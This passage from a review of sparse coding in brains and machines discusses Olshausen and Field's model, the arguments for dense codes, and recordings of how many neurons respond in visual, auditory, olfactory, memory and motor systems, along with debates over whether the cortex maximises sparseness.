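Each *φ* is a pattern that all image patches share, each *a* is the amount of that pattern in the current patch, and *σ* sets the scale. *S* penalises activity, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. One choice was *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). With *σ* = 1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for the code (1, 0) and 0.81 for the code (0.71, 0.71), although the squares of their entries add up to the same total. Learning alternates between finding the best amounts for a batch of patches and adjusting the patterns to reduce the remaining error.

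Olshausen and Field first tried the method on artificial images built from known components. It recovered single pixels from images made of a few pixels, and stripes across the whole image from images made of a few such stripes. They then trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, which produced the V1-like edges. The same penalty gave different patterns for different data, so the edges reflect something about photographs. According to *Linking V1 receptive field properties to optimal coding principles*, methods that only remove simple correlations, such as principal components analysis, fail to find such filters, but independent component analysis, which also reduces more complex dependencies, succeeds.

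How sparse the code is depends partly on the penalty, which Olshausen and Field put in by hand. Before learning, when the 192 patterns were random, the amounts already had a kurtosis of 7.0. Learning raised it to 20 with the same penalty. Only the increase is evidence of a match between patterns and photographs, because the penalty makes the code somewhat sparse whatever the patterns are. The objective also does not predict how many patterns should be active, since that depends on *λ*. Alreja, Nemenman and Rozell (2022), in *Constrained brain volume in an efficient coding model*, tried *λ* values from 0.0004 to 0.30 in a similar model and noted that modellers often treat the level of sparsity as an unknown to fit to data. The V1-like filters are therefore good evidence that small patches of natural images have sparse structure, but weak evidence about how sparse it is. They are no evidence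 about objects or abstract concepts, which patches of 16 by 16 pixels hardly contain.

### Graham's case for sparseness in any learner

Graham, who is writing a book on sparseness with Field, extends the argument from natural images to learning in general. Graham argues that because the environment is sparse, any brain or machine that learns to represent it efficiently will become sparse too, even if nobody designed it to be. As evidence, Graham cites early convolutional networks for recognising images, which tended to learn filters much like those of Olshausen and Field even though their training did not explicitly optimise for sparseness.

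Graham discusses two objections. The first is that the retina and the thalamus, the earliest stages of vision, lack the V1-like filters one might expect if the whole system were optimised for sparseness. Graham calls this fair but replies that retinal filters respond more sparsely than other filters that remove the same amount of correlation. The second is that if the brain's only goal were to minimise activity, death would achieve it best. Graham answers that sparseness is one general goal among several, and that brains need not fully optimise it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because some other goal could explain moderately dense activity in a brain area.

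The evidence from machines is also less direct than it looks. A filter's shape does not determine how many units are active, and the resemblance concerns filters that act directly on the image, not the later layers where one might look for concepts. Graham also reports that when ChatGPT was asked for white noise, in which every pixel is random, the images it produced retained some of the statistics of natural scenes. This suggests that the model is fitted to natural images, but a dense code can be fitted to them too. For example, a code that kept only the leading principal components of photographs would also reproduce white noise badly, because it would blur the fine detail.

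Graham accepts that transformers were not designed to be sparse and that intelligent machines need not be particularly sparse. But Graham blames the design of transformers for their enormous energy use and suspects that sparser designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, will prevail. This is a forecast about engineering, and the success of mixture-of-experts models would not show that learning produces sparseness by itself, because those models are sparse by design. Graham's broader claim is more useful as a prediction, which can be tested by checking whether networks trained without a sparsity penalty become sparse, and in which units or directions.

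### What dense codes offer

One advantage of dense codes is their capacity. Beyeler and colleagues compare a local code, in which each neuron stands for one situation, with a dense code, in which every neuron takes part. With *N* neurons and *M* levels of activity, the local code can represent *N* situations and the dense code *M*^*N*. For 100 on-off neurons, that is 100 situations against about 10³⁰. A sparse code with exactly five of the 100 neurons active can represent about 75 million, which amounts to 26 bits per input, against 100 bits for the dense code. The difference matters if a layer has to pass on a lot of detail at once.

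Dense codes can also make it easier to generalise. If the codes for a dog and a wolf share most of their active units, most of what a later layer learns about dogs will also apply to wolves. A local code allows no such transfer. But overlap also causes the interference that limits associative memory, so the best amount depends on which inputs the system needs to tell apart. Graham adds that dense codes are easier to learn because each new input requires only small adjustments to many units, whereas a sparse code may have to reassign an object to entirely different units as new objects arrive.

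Ramos and colleagues found a related trade-off when comparing four ways of turning images into binary codes. Since the number of active units per image was fixed, they measured how evenly each method used its units across the dataset and how well it kept the codes of similar images similar. Methods that preserved similarity well tended to use their units unevenly, while methods that used them almost as evenly as a random code tended to lose similarity. One method, which learns by local competition between units, used its units very evenly and preserved a moderate amount of similarity.

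None of these advantages depends on biology, but a transformer is under no pressure to save energy. The best reason to expect sparseness in a trained network is therefore the argument that the world presents only a few causes at a time, since networks learn from images and text that come from the same world. But a few causes can still activate nearly all of a layer's units, as they do in the rotated code and in superposition. The argument therefore supports few active concepts rather than few active units, and only for inputs that consist of a few causes at a time.

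## How many neurons respond to a natural image

Photographs of natural scenes are the standard example of inputs with few causes, so the visual cortex is an obvious place to look for sparse codes. Estimates of the share of its neurons that respond to an average photograph range from about 0.5% to more than 12%. The experiments differ in species, cortical layer and recording method, but some of the disagreement comes only from how they define a response.

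### One neuron at a time

The first measurements came from single electrodes, so they describe lifetime sparseness. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, recorded 14 neurons in two macaques while showing them 23 faces and 45 other pictures, mostly natural scenes. They kept only cells that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best other picture. Even these selective cells averaged 0.65 on the original scale, where 1 means equal responses to everything. That is 0.36 on the rescaled index, less sparse than an exponential distribution, which scores 0.5.

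Spontaneous firing explains much of this. One of the cells fired at 20 spikes per second before any picture appeared. Faces raised its rate by 27 on average, and other pictures lowered it by 3. When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each cell's spontaneous rate and set negative results to zero, the average index rose to 0.68. So the same 14 cells are denser than the exponential case without the subtraction and sparser with it. Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the unsubtracted figure, because models of how many memories a network can store use the total firing rate.

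The cells also responded to many different faces. A cell's firing rate carried an average of 0.39 bits about which of 20 faces the monkey was seeing, but identifying the face takes 4.3 bits. So although these cells were chosen for their selectivity, identifying a face required a group of them.

*Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) reported higher values from 61 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two macaques. The monkeys were shown short films imitating what a cell receives as the gaze moves across a photograph. Some films covered only the cell's classical receptive field, the region in which a stimulus can make the cell fire by itself, and others were up to four times as wide. The mean index rose from 0.41 for the smallest films to 0.62 for the largest. The paper prints these values as 41% and 62%, but they are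 not percentages of cells or images. In film frames where the area around the receptive field had a significant effect, it suppressed the cell about 4.5 times as often as it excited it.

These values depend on treating each film frame, which lasted 13.8 milliseconds, as a separate stimulus. Many cells fired a brief burst after each simulated eye movement and then quietened, which raises the score even if the cell is not very selective. When Vinje and Gallant averaged over each simulated fixation instead, the index still increased with film size, from 0.23 for the smallest films to 0.45 for the largest. Random sequences of gratings produced about the same sparseness as the natural films, so the scores are not specific to natural scenes.

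Vinje and Gallant also took the kurtosis of a histogram as evidence of population sparseness. The histogram pooled the responses of all cells to all frames, and its kurtosis rose from 4.1 to 10.2 as the films got larger, compared with 6 for an exponential distribution. But a pooled histogram doesn't show which cell responded to which frame. The three codes with four neurons and four stimuli described earlier all produce the same histogram, with four ones and twelve zeros, even though their population sparseness differs.

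Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, found much denser responses. They flashed natural scenes at anaesthetised ferrets and recorded 89 neurons. Only 12 responded to fewer than 5% of the images, while half responded to more than 25%, so an average image must have activated more than an eighth of the cells. Responses also varied between showings of the same image, which inflated the sparseness scores, presumably because chance variation can be mistaken for selectivity. Tolhurst and colleagues concluded that their data did not fit a code in which neurons fire rarely but reliably.

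### Three assumptions about sparse codes

Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, examined three assumptions that researchers had made, partly because theorists and experimenters meant different things by "sparse". One was that a code with high lifetime sparseness needs few spikes. This is false because doubling every firing rate leaves the sparseness index unchanged. Another was that lifetime sparseness implies population sparseness, but the codes with four neurons are counterexamples.

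Testing the third assumption, that the brain maximises lifetime sparseness, required data. Willmore and colleagues measured lifetime sparseness in macaques viewing natural images, in V1 and in V2 and V4, two areas further along the visual pathway. If each stage made the code sparser, lifetime sparseness should be higher in V4 than in V1, but it did not increase. It could have increased, because responses in all three areas were close to exponentially distributed. Firing rates during a difficult visual task were also higher than the theoretical limits based on energy supply.

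Willmore and colleagues suggest a different goal, which is to maximize capacity for a fixed number of spikes. An exponential distribution of firing rates does this because it has the greatest entropy of any distribution with the same mean. A neuron with this distribution responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few, but no clear gap separates silence from activity, so it is hard to say how many images activate it.

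### A thousand neurons at once

Electrodes detect neurons by their spikes, so they can easily miss quiet cells. The small, tightly packed cells in the upper layers of V1 pose a further problem. Tang and colleagues avoided these problems with two-photon calcium imaging. They used a virus to make neurons produce a protein that brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. They then filmed the brightness of individual cells through a microscope, in a square of cortex 0.85 millimetres wide in layer 2 of V1. Two awake macaques each saw 2,250 patches of natural photographs three times, for one second each time.

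An average image drove 0.49% of the first monkey's 1,225 neurons above half of their peak response, and 0.42% of the second monkey's 982. Tang and colleagues describe this as about ten times sparser than earlier estimates. They chose the half-peak count because calcium imaging captures firing below about 10 spikes per second poorly, and errors at low rates strongly affect the Treves-Rolls index. The half-peak count is much less sensitive to such errors, but it leaves out weak responses.

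The percentage is also small because the threshold depends on each cell's best response, which tends to be higher when more images are shown. Over 2,250 images, a neuron with exponentially distributed responses and an index of 0.5 will typically peak at about eight times its mean response, so only about 2% of the images will drive it above half of that peak. Over 100 images, the same neuron will usually have a lower peak, and the share will be about 9%. The macaque cells were still about four times sparser than this exponential neuron, but that difference is much smaller than one might guess from comparing 0.49% with an index of 0.5.

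The selection of cells could have the opposite effect and make the percentage too high. Many neurons were too dim at rest to see, so Tang and colleagues located them by looking for spots that brightened during at least one image. This method would leave neurons that never responded out of both the 1,225 and the 982. Tang and colleagues argue that they showed enough images to activate virtually every cell in view.

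### Where the information is

Tang and colleagues also tested how well the strongest responses identify an image. Their decoder averaged the population's responses to each image over two of the three showings. It then compared the response from the remaining showing with all 2,250 averages and chose the closest. Using all the responses, the decoder was right 54% of the time for the first monkey and 38% for the second, compared with 0.04% for guessing.

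They then kept only the largest 0.5% of responses, about six per image in the first monkey and five in the second, and set the rest to zero. Accuracy was 28% in the first monkey and 21% in the second, just over half of what the full population allowed, which is impressive for so few responses. But reaching 99% of the achievable accuracy took the top 40% of responses in the first monkey and the top 30% in the second, or roughly 490 and 290 per image. So few neurons respond strongly to an image, but information about it is spread over many more.

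In the reverse test, removing the top 0.5% of responses halved the accuracy, and removing the top 5% reduced it almost to zero. These results probably understate what the weaker responses could contribute to a decoder designed for them, because the decoder in this test treats a removed response as a real zero. The cell that should identify the image then appears silent, which can cause more errors than having no data from that cell.

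The share of responses needed also depends on how they are ranked. Ranking by absolute size favours cells with high peaks. When Tang and colleagues instead ranked each response relative to its own cell's peak, as in the sparseness measure, they needed the top 1.5% to reach half of the achievable accuracy. The 0.5% of cells above half-peak are therefore a different set from the 0.5% of responses that gave half the accuracy, and the two figures match by coincidence.

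### The same contrast in mice

*Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (Yoshida and Ohki, 2020) used calcium imaging in mouse V1. The main dataset covers 24 small regions in 14 anaesthetised mice, with a median of 560 cells per region and 200 images. About 85% of the cells responded to the images in some way, but a typical image produced a significant response in only 2.5% of them. A grating moving in any one direction produced a response in 12.5% of the same cells, so poor recordings do not explain the low figure.

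The population index in these recordings was only 0.36, well below the exponential value, even though just 2.5% of cells passed the significance test. In a region of 560 cells, that is 14 cells. If those 14 had fired equally and the rest had been silent, the index would have been about 0.98. An index of 0.36 corresponds to an effective number of about 360 active cells. The difference comes from the cells that failed the test. Each one's measured response may be small or mostly noise, but there are hundreds of them, and the index includes them all.

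Yoshida and Ohki disagree with Tang and colleagues about whether these other cells are useful. They reconstructed each image from the cells' activity by estimating the strength of 1,248 small striped patterns. For each pattern, one model used all the cells and another used only the cells whose responses were related to that pattern. The selective model did about as well or slightly better. Yoshida and Ohki conclude that a few highly responsive neurons are enough to decode an image and that the others make decoding worse.

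The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The mouse reconstructions were rough, with a typical pixel correlation of 0.33 with the original, whereas the macaque decoder had to distinguish an image from 2,249 others. Faint responses may help with fine distinctions even if they add nothing to a rough reconstruction. A regression that assigns a weight to every cell can also fit noise, so worse performance with more cells doesn't prove that the added cells carry no information.

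### Few active neurons, many dimensions

Even if only a few neurons respond strongly to each image, a few numbers may not be enough to summarise the population's activity across images. The number of dimensions needed depends on how responses differ between images, which can't be determined by counting the neurons active for a single image.

Suppose each image activates a new random set of 5 neurons out of 1,000, all equally strongly. Only 0.5% of the neurons are active on any image. Over many images, however, every neuron is sometimes active, and the variance is spread evenly over 999 perpendicular directions. Principal components analysis would find no small set of directions that captures most of it. If the same 5 neurons responded to every image, with varying strength, the share of active neurons would still be 0.5%, but the activity would have at most 5 dimensions. If all 1,000 neurons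 were always active but their activity rose and fell together, it would have only one dimension.

The mouse recordings look more like the first case than the second. Yoshida and Ohki found that the groups of cells responding to two images overlapped by only about 5%. This rules out a small set of neurons that responds to everything, though it doesn't measure dimensionality.

In the inferotemporal cortex, Lehky and colleagues found that extreme values were rarer among one neuron's responses to many pictures than among many neurons' responses to one picture. They infer that each neuron prefers a feature simple enough to occur often, and that the neurons as a group prefer a large variety of features. This would count against theories in which the brain builds objects from a small set of standard parts.

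### Neurons that respond in both directions

Counting active neurons also assumes that a neuron signals something only by firing more. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) reports many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 that also signal by firing less. These cells have a raised baseline rate, which one kind of image content increases and a different kind decreases. For example, one arrangement of contours excites some V4 cells and a different arrangement suppresses them.

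Electrode recordings could not cover enough images to map both ends of a neuron's response range, so Karantzas and colleagues trained networks to predict each neuron's responses and then ran the networks on 1.2 million photographs. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the networks predicted well. They measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, which is high when a few responses lie far above the rest. They called a neuron non-sparse if its skewness was below 2, the value for an exponential distribution. 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%) were non-sparse.

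In the non-sparse V4 neurons, responses changed gradually between the two extremes. An image's similarity to the most exciting and the most suppressive pictures explained, on average, 23% of the variance in these neurons' predicted responses, compared with 13% for the sparse neurons. A count of strongly active cells would miss half of what such a neuron can signal, because it would treat a drop below baseline as inactivity. Karantzas and colleagues describe the visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse. They add that the population could still be sparse if different neurons respond to different images, but they did not measure this.

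The classification relies on responses predicted by neural networks. The skewness of predicted and recorded responses correlated at only 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, and a network that underestimates rare, very strong responses would make neurons look less sparse than they are. Nearly half of the V4 neurons were also excluded because the networks predicted their responses poorly, although prediction quality was only weakly related to skewness.

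The apparent conflict with Tang and colleagues comes partly from how sparseness is defined. A neuron with a skewness just under 2 counts as non-sparse, even though it would exceed half its peak on only about 2% of 2,250 images. Differences in method may explain the rest. Tang and colleagues imaged a single upper layer with a technique that measures low firing rates poorly, so it probably misses many dips below baseline. Karantzas and colleagues sampled neurons at various depths with electrodes, which are more likely to detect active cells.

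### The results side by side

The last column of the table gives the score of a neuron or population with exponential responses, as a common reference point for measures that aren't directly comparable.

| Source | Area | Measure | Result | Exponential responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls and Tovee | Macaque temporal cortex, face-selective cells | Lifetime index | 0.36; 0.68 after subtracting spontaneous firing | 0.5 |
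| Vinje and Gallant | Macaque V1 | Lifetime index | 0.41 to 0.62 by film size; 0.23 to 0.45 averaged over fixations | 0.5 |
| Tolhurst and colleagues | Ferret V1 | Share of images that a cell responds to | Over 25% for half of the cells | Depends on the criterion |
| Willmore and colleagues | Macaque V1, V2, V4 | Shape of the response distribution | Close to exponential | – |
| Tang and colleagues | Macaque V1, layer 2 | Share of cells above half of their peak, per image | 0.49% and 0.42% | About 2% for 2,250 images |
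| Yoshida and Ohki | Mouse V1 | Share of cells with a significant response, per image | 2.5% | Depends on the criterion |
| Yoshida and Ohki | Mouse V1 | Population index | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Karantzas and colleagues | Macaque V1 and V4 | Share of cells with skewness below 2 | 71% and 82% | Skewness of exactly 2 |

Most of the index values are below 0.5 or not far above it, so by this measure the visual cortex is at most moderately sparse. The very low percentages all come from counting only responses that exceed a high threshold.

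Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022) recorded 217 V1 neurons while macaques looked freely around pictures. Their paper, *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1 during active visual sensing*, compares its own index with the percentages of Tang and colleagues. Its methods section defines lifetime sparseness as the rescaled index, which Tang and colleagues never computed. Neither measure can be converted into the other without the full set of responses, because the index also depends on all the weak ones.

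## How many neurons respond in hearing, smell, memory and movement

By the Treves-Rolls index, the visual cortex is at most moderately sparse, yet researchers often treat sparse coding as a rule for the whole brain. In *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing*, Hines, Nordström and Barron (2026) call sparse coding "standard in biological systems" because they think animals could not tell objects apart if the sets of neurons representing them overlapped too much. Their model is designed to keep only about 5% of its 1,024 output units active for each image, so its success is not evidence that brains follow the rule. Recordings outside the visual system support the rule for smell and memory, but much less for movement.

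### Broadly tuned neurons in the auditory cortex

Hromádka and colleagues pressed a fine glass pipette against individual cells in the auditory cortex of awake rats. To avoid missing quiet cells, they searched using the pipette's electrical resistance, which doesn't depend on whether a cell is firing. They tested 145 neurons with tones, sweeps in pitch, bursts of white noise and natural sounds.

Fewer than 5% of neurons were strongly active at any moment, whatever the type of sound. This included white noise, which contains all frequencies at once, although only 23 neurons were tested with it. The number of strongly active neurons therefore doesn't track the number of frequencies in a sound.

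Tuning to pitch was generally broad, and a few neurons responded across the whole range of four or five octaves. Hromádka and colleagues attribute the sparseness to three causes other than narrow tuning. Half of the neurons showed no detectable change in firing to any of the simple sounds. Many of the others responded only briefly, for example just after a tone ended. Only about a quarter of the statistically significant responses exceeded the threshold of 20 spikes per second. So even when few neurons are active, each may respond to a wide range of sounds.

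Firing rates in silence also differed greatly between neurons, with a median of 2.8 spikes per second and a mean of 4.9. About 16% of the neurons produced half of all the spikes. The rates followed a lognormal distribution (their logarithms formed a bell curve). A lognormal distribution with this median and mean has a Treves-Rolls index of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for an exponential one. The population would therefore score as fairly sparse even in silence, because some cells always fire more than others. This does not affect the 5% figure, which counts changes from baseline.

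All seven neurons with average responses above 20 spikes per second had narrow spikes, which are typical of certain inhibitory cells, so the most active cells may not be the ones that pass information on. Firing rates were lower in layer 2 than in the other layers. Tang and colleagues imaged layer 2 of the visual cortex, so their very low percentages may not be typical of the whole cortex.

Neurons in the auditory cortex can also carry information about sounds that have already ended. In *A sparse code for natural sound context in auditory cortex*, López Espejo and David (2023) played ferrets sequences of one-second natural sounds and compared each neuron's response to the same sound after two different preceding sounds. They made about 500,000 comparisons across 1,724 neurons. Only 9% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, but 72% of the neurons showed at least one. An average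 neuron was sensitive to 11% of the sound combinations it was tested on, while all the neurons at a recording site were together sensitive to 53%.

López Espejo and David then tested whether this sparseness was useful. They altered the recorded responses so that the preceding sound affected all neurons at a site equally, while keeping the total size of the effect the same. A decoder became much worse at identifying the preceding sound. But this change made the code redundant as well as dense, because every neuron carried the same signal about the preceding sound. The decoder might have done much better with a dense code in which each neuron responded in its own way.

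### Smell, and what happens without inhibition

In fruit flies, smell signals pass through projection neurons to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, where flies form memories of odours. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) cites an experiment in which odours activated 59% of the projection neurons on average, but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. A Kenyon cell usually fires only if several of its inputs are active together. On each side of the brain, a single large neuron called APL also inhibits the Kenyon cells, and the more they fire, the more it inhibits them.

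*Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) tested what happens when this inhibition stops. The researchers bred flies in which a heat-sensitive protein could block the output of APL. By chance, some flies had the protein in both APL neurons and others in neither, so flies of the same strain could serve as controls. The researchers gave 694 flies electric shocks together with one odour, waited five minutes, and let them choose between that odour and another.

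When the two odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4, flies with APL blocked learned to tell them apart less well than controls did. When the second odour was very different, blocking APL made no difference. Brain imaging showed that without APL's inhibition, each mixture activated more Kenyon cells and the responses to the two mixtures became more alike, which may explain the poorer learning. The response to the very different odour did not spread to more cells.

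This is unusually direct evidence that a sparse code helps an animal, though Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL could have had some other effect. They conclude that sparseness matters only because it reduces overlap between the responses to different odours. Earlier experiments had shown that partly reducing APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter could improve learning, but Lin and colleagues found that this left the sparseness of the responses unchanged.

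A code can also be too sparse. *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* describes an experiment in which researchers artificially activated Kenyon cells while giving flies electric shocks. Flies with about 76 activated cells showed no learning, but flies with about 116 showed clear learning. Those are roughly 4% and 6% of all Kenyon cells, so the natural level is close to the minimum that worked in this experiment. Parnas and colleagues add that if each odour activated only one cell, the fly would miss the odour whenever that cell failed to respond. Some overlap also helps a fly treat similar mixtures as the same smell.

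How sparse the Kenyon cells appear depends on how researchers combine repeated tests. Srinivasan, Daste and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice*, analysed 124 Kenyon cells tested six times with each of seven odours. About 12% of the cells responded on a single presentation, about 35% responded at least once in six, and only about 5% were reliable, meaning that they responded on more than half of the presentations. In the mouse's olfactory cortex, 12% of 285 cells responded on a single presentation and 48% responded at least once in eight. Part of this increase is expected, because more presentations give each cell more chances to cross the threshold. But Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the unreliable cells are useful, because their responses to very similar odours overlap less than those of the reliable cells.

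Later stages of processing are not always sparser. In mice, the cortex sends signals back to the olfactory bulb, an earlier stage. *Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb by feedforward input* reports that the nerve endings carrying these signals respond to a broader range of odours than sensory neurons in the nose do.

### Cells for familiar people

The sparsest of these codes is in the human medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) found cells there that respond to very different pictures of the same person or landmark. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could tell from these cells which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person.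 These cells are therefore some of the best candidates for neurons that represent concepts.

It is hard to tell how many things such a cell responds to, because patients see only about a hundred pictures. In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, approached this as a problem in probability. Let *a* be the share of all familiar things that a cell responds to, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. If the cell responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability density of *a* becomes proportional to

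*a*^*s* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

If a cell responds to one picture out of 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1%, but values from about 0.2% to 5% remain plausible. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined the responses of all the cells recorded in each session, using 1,425 units from 11 patients. The average estimate of *a* was 0.54% with a strict threshold for a response and 1.2% with a looser one. They concluded that the most likely value was between 0.2% and 1%.

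Even a value this low doesn't mean one cell per concept. If the region has about a billion neurons, 0.54% means that about 5 million respond to each picture. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a typical cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

The estimate assumes that all cells are equally selective, but the data cast doubt on this. At 0.54%, about 16 of the 42 units in an average session should have responded to at least one picture, with each responding to about 1.3 pictures. Only about 8 units did, and each must have responded to about 2 pictures on average. Some cells may therefore have had nothing to do with recognising objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, their average estimates rose to 0.9% and 1.8%. But the true share of active neurons could be lower than they estimated, because electrodes miss silent cells and the patients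 saw mostly familiar people and places.

*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* found a much denser code for broader categories. The study used recordings from 24 patients to decode which of five categories a picture belonged to. On average, only about 19% to 28% of the neurons contributed nothing to decoding a given category. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier results, because a cell that responds to just one animal can still help a decoder recognise the category of animals, and a neuron can contribute without firing strongly.

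### Dense activity during movement

Granule cells in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, make up more than half of the neurons in the human brain. They receive signals from far fewer mossy fibres and pass them to Purkinje cells. In an influential theory, Marr and Albus proposed that each granule cell responds to a particular combination of inputs and therefore fires rarely. This would let a Purkinje cell learn a separate response to each situation.

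Recordings from moving animals have mostly found widespread activity among cerebellar granule cells. *Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice* (Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues, 2012) found that granule cell activity increased widely when mice walked. *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior* (Sylvester, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found that a significant fraction of granule cells was active at any time in zebrafish whose eyes were following a moving pattern. The review *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* describes results from three laboratories that generally show large groups of granule cells active together, with some evidence for sparse coding too.

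The same cells can be quiet at other times. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* reports very low firing rates in resting mice and large increases when they walked. Some cells carried enough information to reconstruct the sequence of steps. A single percentage of active granule cells would therefore be misleading without a description of what the animal was doing.

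*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the dense activity. In the paper's model, each granule cell computes a random weighted sum of its inputs and fires only if the sum exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the code sparser. A model Purkinje cell then learns from examples to produce the right output.

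When the task was to sort random inputs into two categories, the model always worked best with fewer than 10% of its granule cells active. When the output had to change smoothly with the input, as in controlling a movement, the model often worked best with a much higher share active, especially when the output changed slowly and there were few examples to learn from.

The reason is that similar inputs share more active cells when activity is denser. Two inputs 60 degrees apart share two thirds of their active cells if half of the model's granule cells are active for each input, but only about a quarter if 5% are active. As with the codes for a dog and a wolf, sharing cells helps only if the two inputs need similar responses. Xie and colleagues' model shows why the cerebellum and the mushroom body might benefit from different levels of sparseness despite their similar wiring, though they did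 not measure activity in real brains.

The motor cortex, which helps to control voluntary movement, is another example of dense coding. In a standard simplified description, a neuron there fires most for arm movements in its preferred direction, *θ*₀, and less as the direction *θ* moves away from it:

rate = *b* + *k* cos(*θ* − *θ*₀)

Here *b* is the neuron's average rate and *k* is how strongly direction affects it. Over evenly spaced directions, such a neuron has a lifetime index of at most about one third, even if it falls silent for movements opposite its preferred direction. Each neuron's rate is also a constant plus fixed multiples of cos *θ* and sin *θ*, so the combined activity of any number of neurons varies in at most two dimensions.

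Real movements involve more than direction, and the activity changes as a movement unfolds. But Xie and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the motor cortex has far fewer dimensions than neurons. Many neurons therefore take part in a few shared patterns, which is the opposite of using separate cells for different movements. Beyeler and colleagues argue that a form of sparse coding explains responses in many brain areas, but they accept that it might not apply to motor areas.

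### Exceptions to the pattern

Neural codes tend to be sparse when they separate and store items and dense when they support continuous control. The mushroom body and the cerebellum are the most useful comparison because they have similar wiring, but the recordings also differ in species, stimuli and method. The auditory cortex fits this pattern less well, because sounds vary continuously, yet few of its neurons are strongly active at once.

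Some neurons involved in movement are also extremely selective. Hahnloser, Kozhevnikov and Fee found neurons in zebra finches that each fire at only one moment of the bird's song. Singing requires continuous control of muscles, but a song is also a memorised sequence, so having separate neurons for each moment may help.

Place cells in the hippocampus are a clearer exception. Each one fires when an animal is in a particular place, and Science in the Classroom's *The original GPS* describes similar cells in epilepsy patients exploring a virtual environment. Position is continuous, but place cells can represent it sparsely. Suppose 1,000 place cells each respond to a 10-centimetre stretch of a 2-metre track, with the stretches spread evenly. Only 50 cells, or 5%, are active at most points, and places more than 10 centimetres apart share no active cells. This could help an animal remember what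 happened in each place. But the 50 active cells together represent just one number, the animal's position along the track.

Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, also represent position, but each fires in many places that form a regular triangular pattern. If each place is a circle half as wide as the distance between neighbouring centres, a grid cell is active over about 23% of the floor. We therefore cannot predict how densely neurons will represent a quantity just from knowing that it is continuous.

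## Does cortex maximise sparseness, and can a dense code look sparse?

Even a perfect measurement of sparseness would not show whether evolution or learning has optimised the cortex for it, because nobody knows how sparse an optimised cortex should be. A neuron that responds only to vertical edges will be quiet for most images whatever the purpose of the code. Berkes and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring changes in sparseness instead of its level. They reasoned that if the visual cortex learns a sparse code for natural scenes, its responses should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, and should be sparsest when the animal is awake. They found that responses became less sparse with visual experience and were least sparse when the animal was awake.

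### Sparseness falls as ferrets grow up

Berkes and colleagues first tested the developmental prediction on a model similar to Olshausen and Field's, with 48 units. The model's lifetime and population sparseness both rose steadily as it learned from patches of natural images. They then recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets watching scenes from a film. The ferrets ranged in age from about 29 days, when their eyes had just opened, to 151 days.

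Older ferrets had less sparse responses. The Spearman correlation with age, which would be −1 if every older animal had a lower score than every younger one, was −0.65 for the lifetime index and −0.75 for the population index. The neurons also became more dependent on one another. Berkes and colleagues compared how often each combination of neurons fired together with how often it would have if the neurons were independent, and this gap grew with age. In a system learning to remove redundancy, the gap should shrink.

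Each electrode picked up spikes from several cells, which lowers the sparseness scores because a group of cells responds to more images than any single cell in it. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between ages. That seems right as long as the electrodes picked up similar numbers of cells in young and old animals.

In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied that a sparse coding model need not become sparser as it learns. In their model, neurons inhibit one another, and each adjusts its threshold until it fires at a target average rate. When they started the network with high thresholds and strong inhibition, it fired very little at first, and its sparseness fell as learning lowered the thresholds. When they started it with low thresholds and weak inhibition, its sparseness rose.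 Both networks ended with similar sparseness, and their filters matched 250 receptive fields from macaque V1 about equally well.

Zylberberg and DeWeese also got sparseness to fall during learning in Olshausen and Field's original program, by changing only the size of the random patterns it starts with. If the patterns are faint, the model needs large amounts of them to reconstruct an image. Large amounts incur a large activity penalty, so many units stay close to zero. As the patterns grow stronger, smaller amounts are enough and more units take part, so sparseness falls. If the patterns start out too strong, sparseness rises instead.

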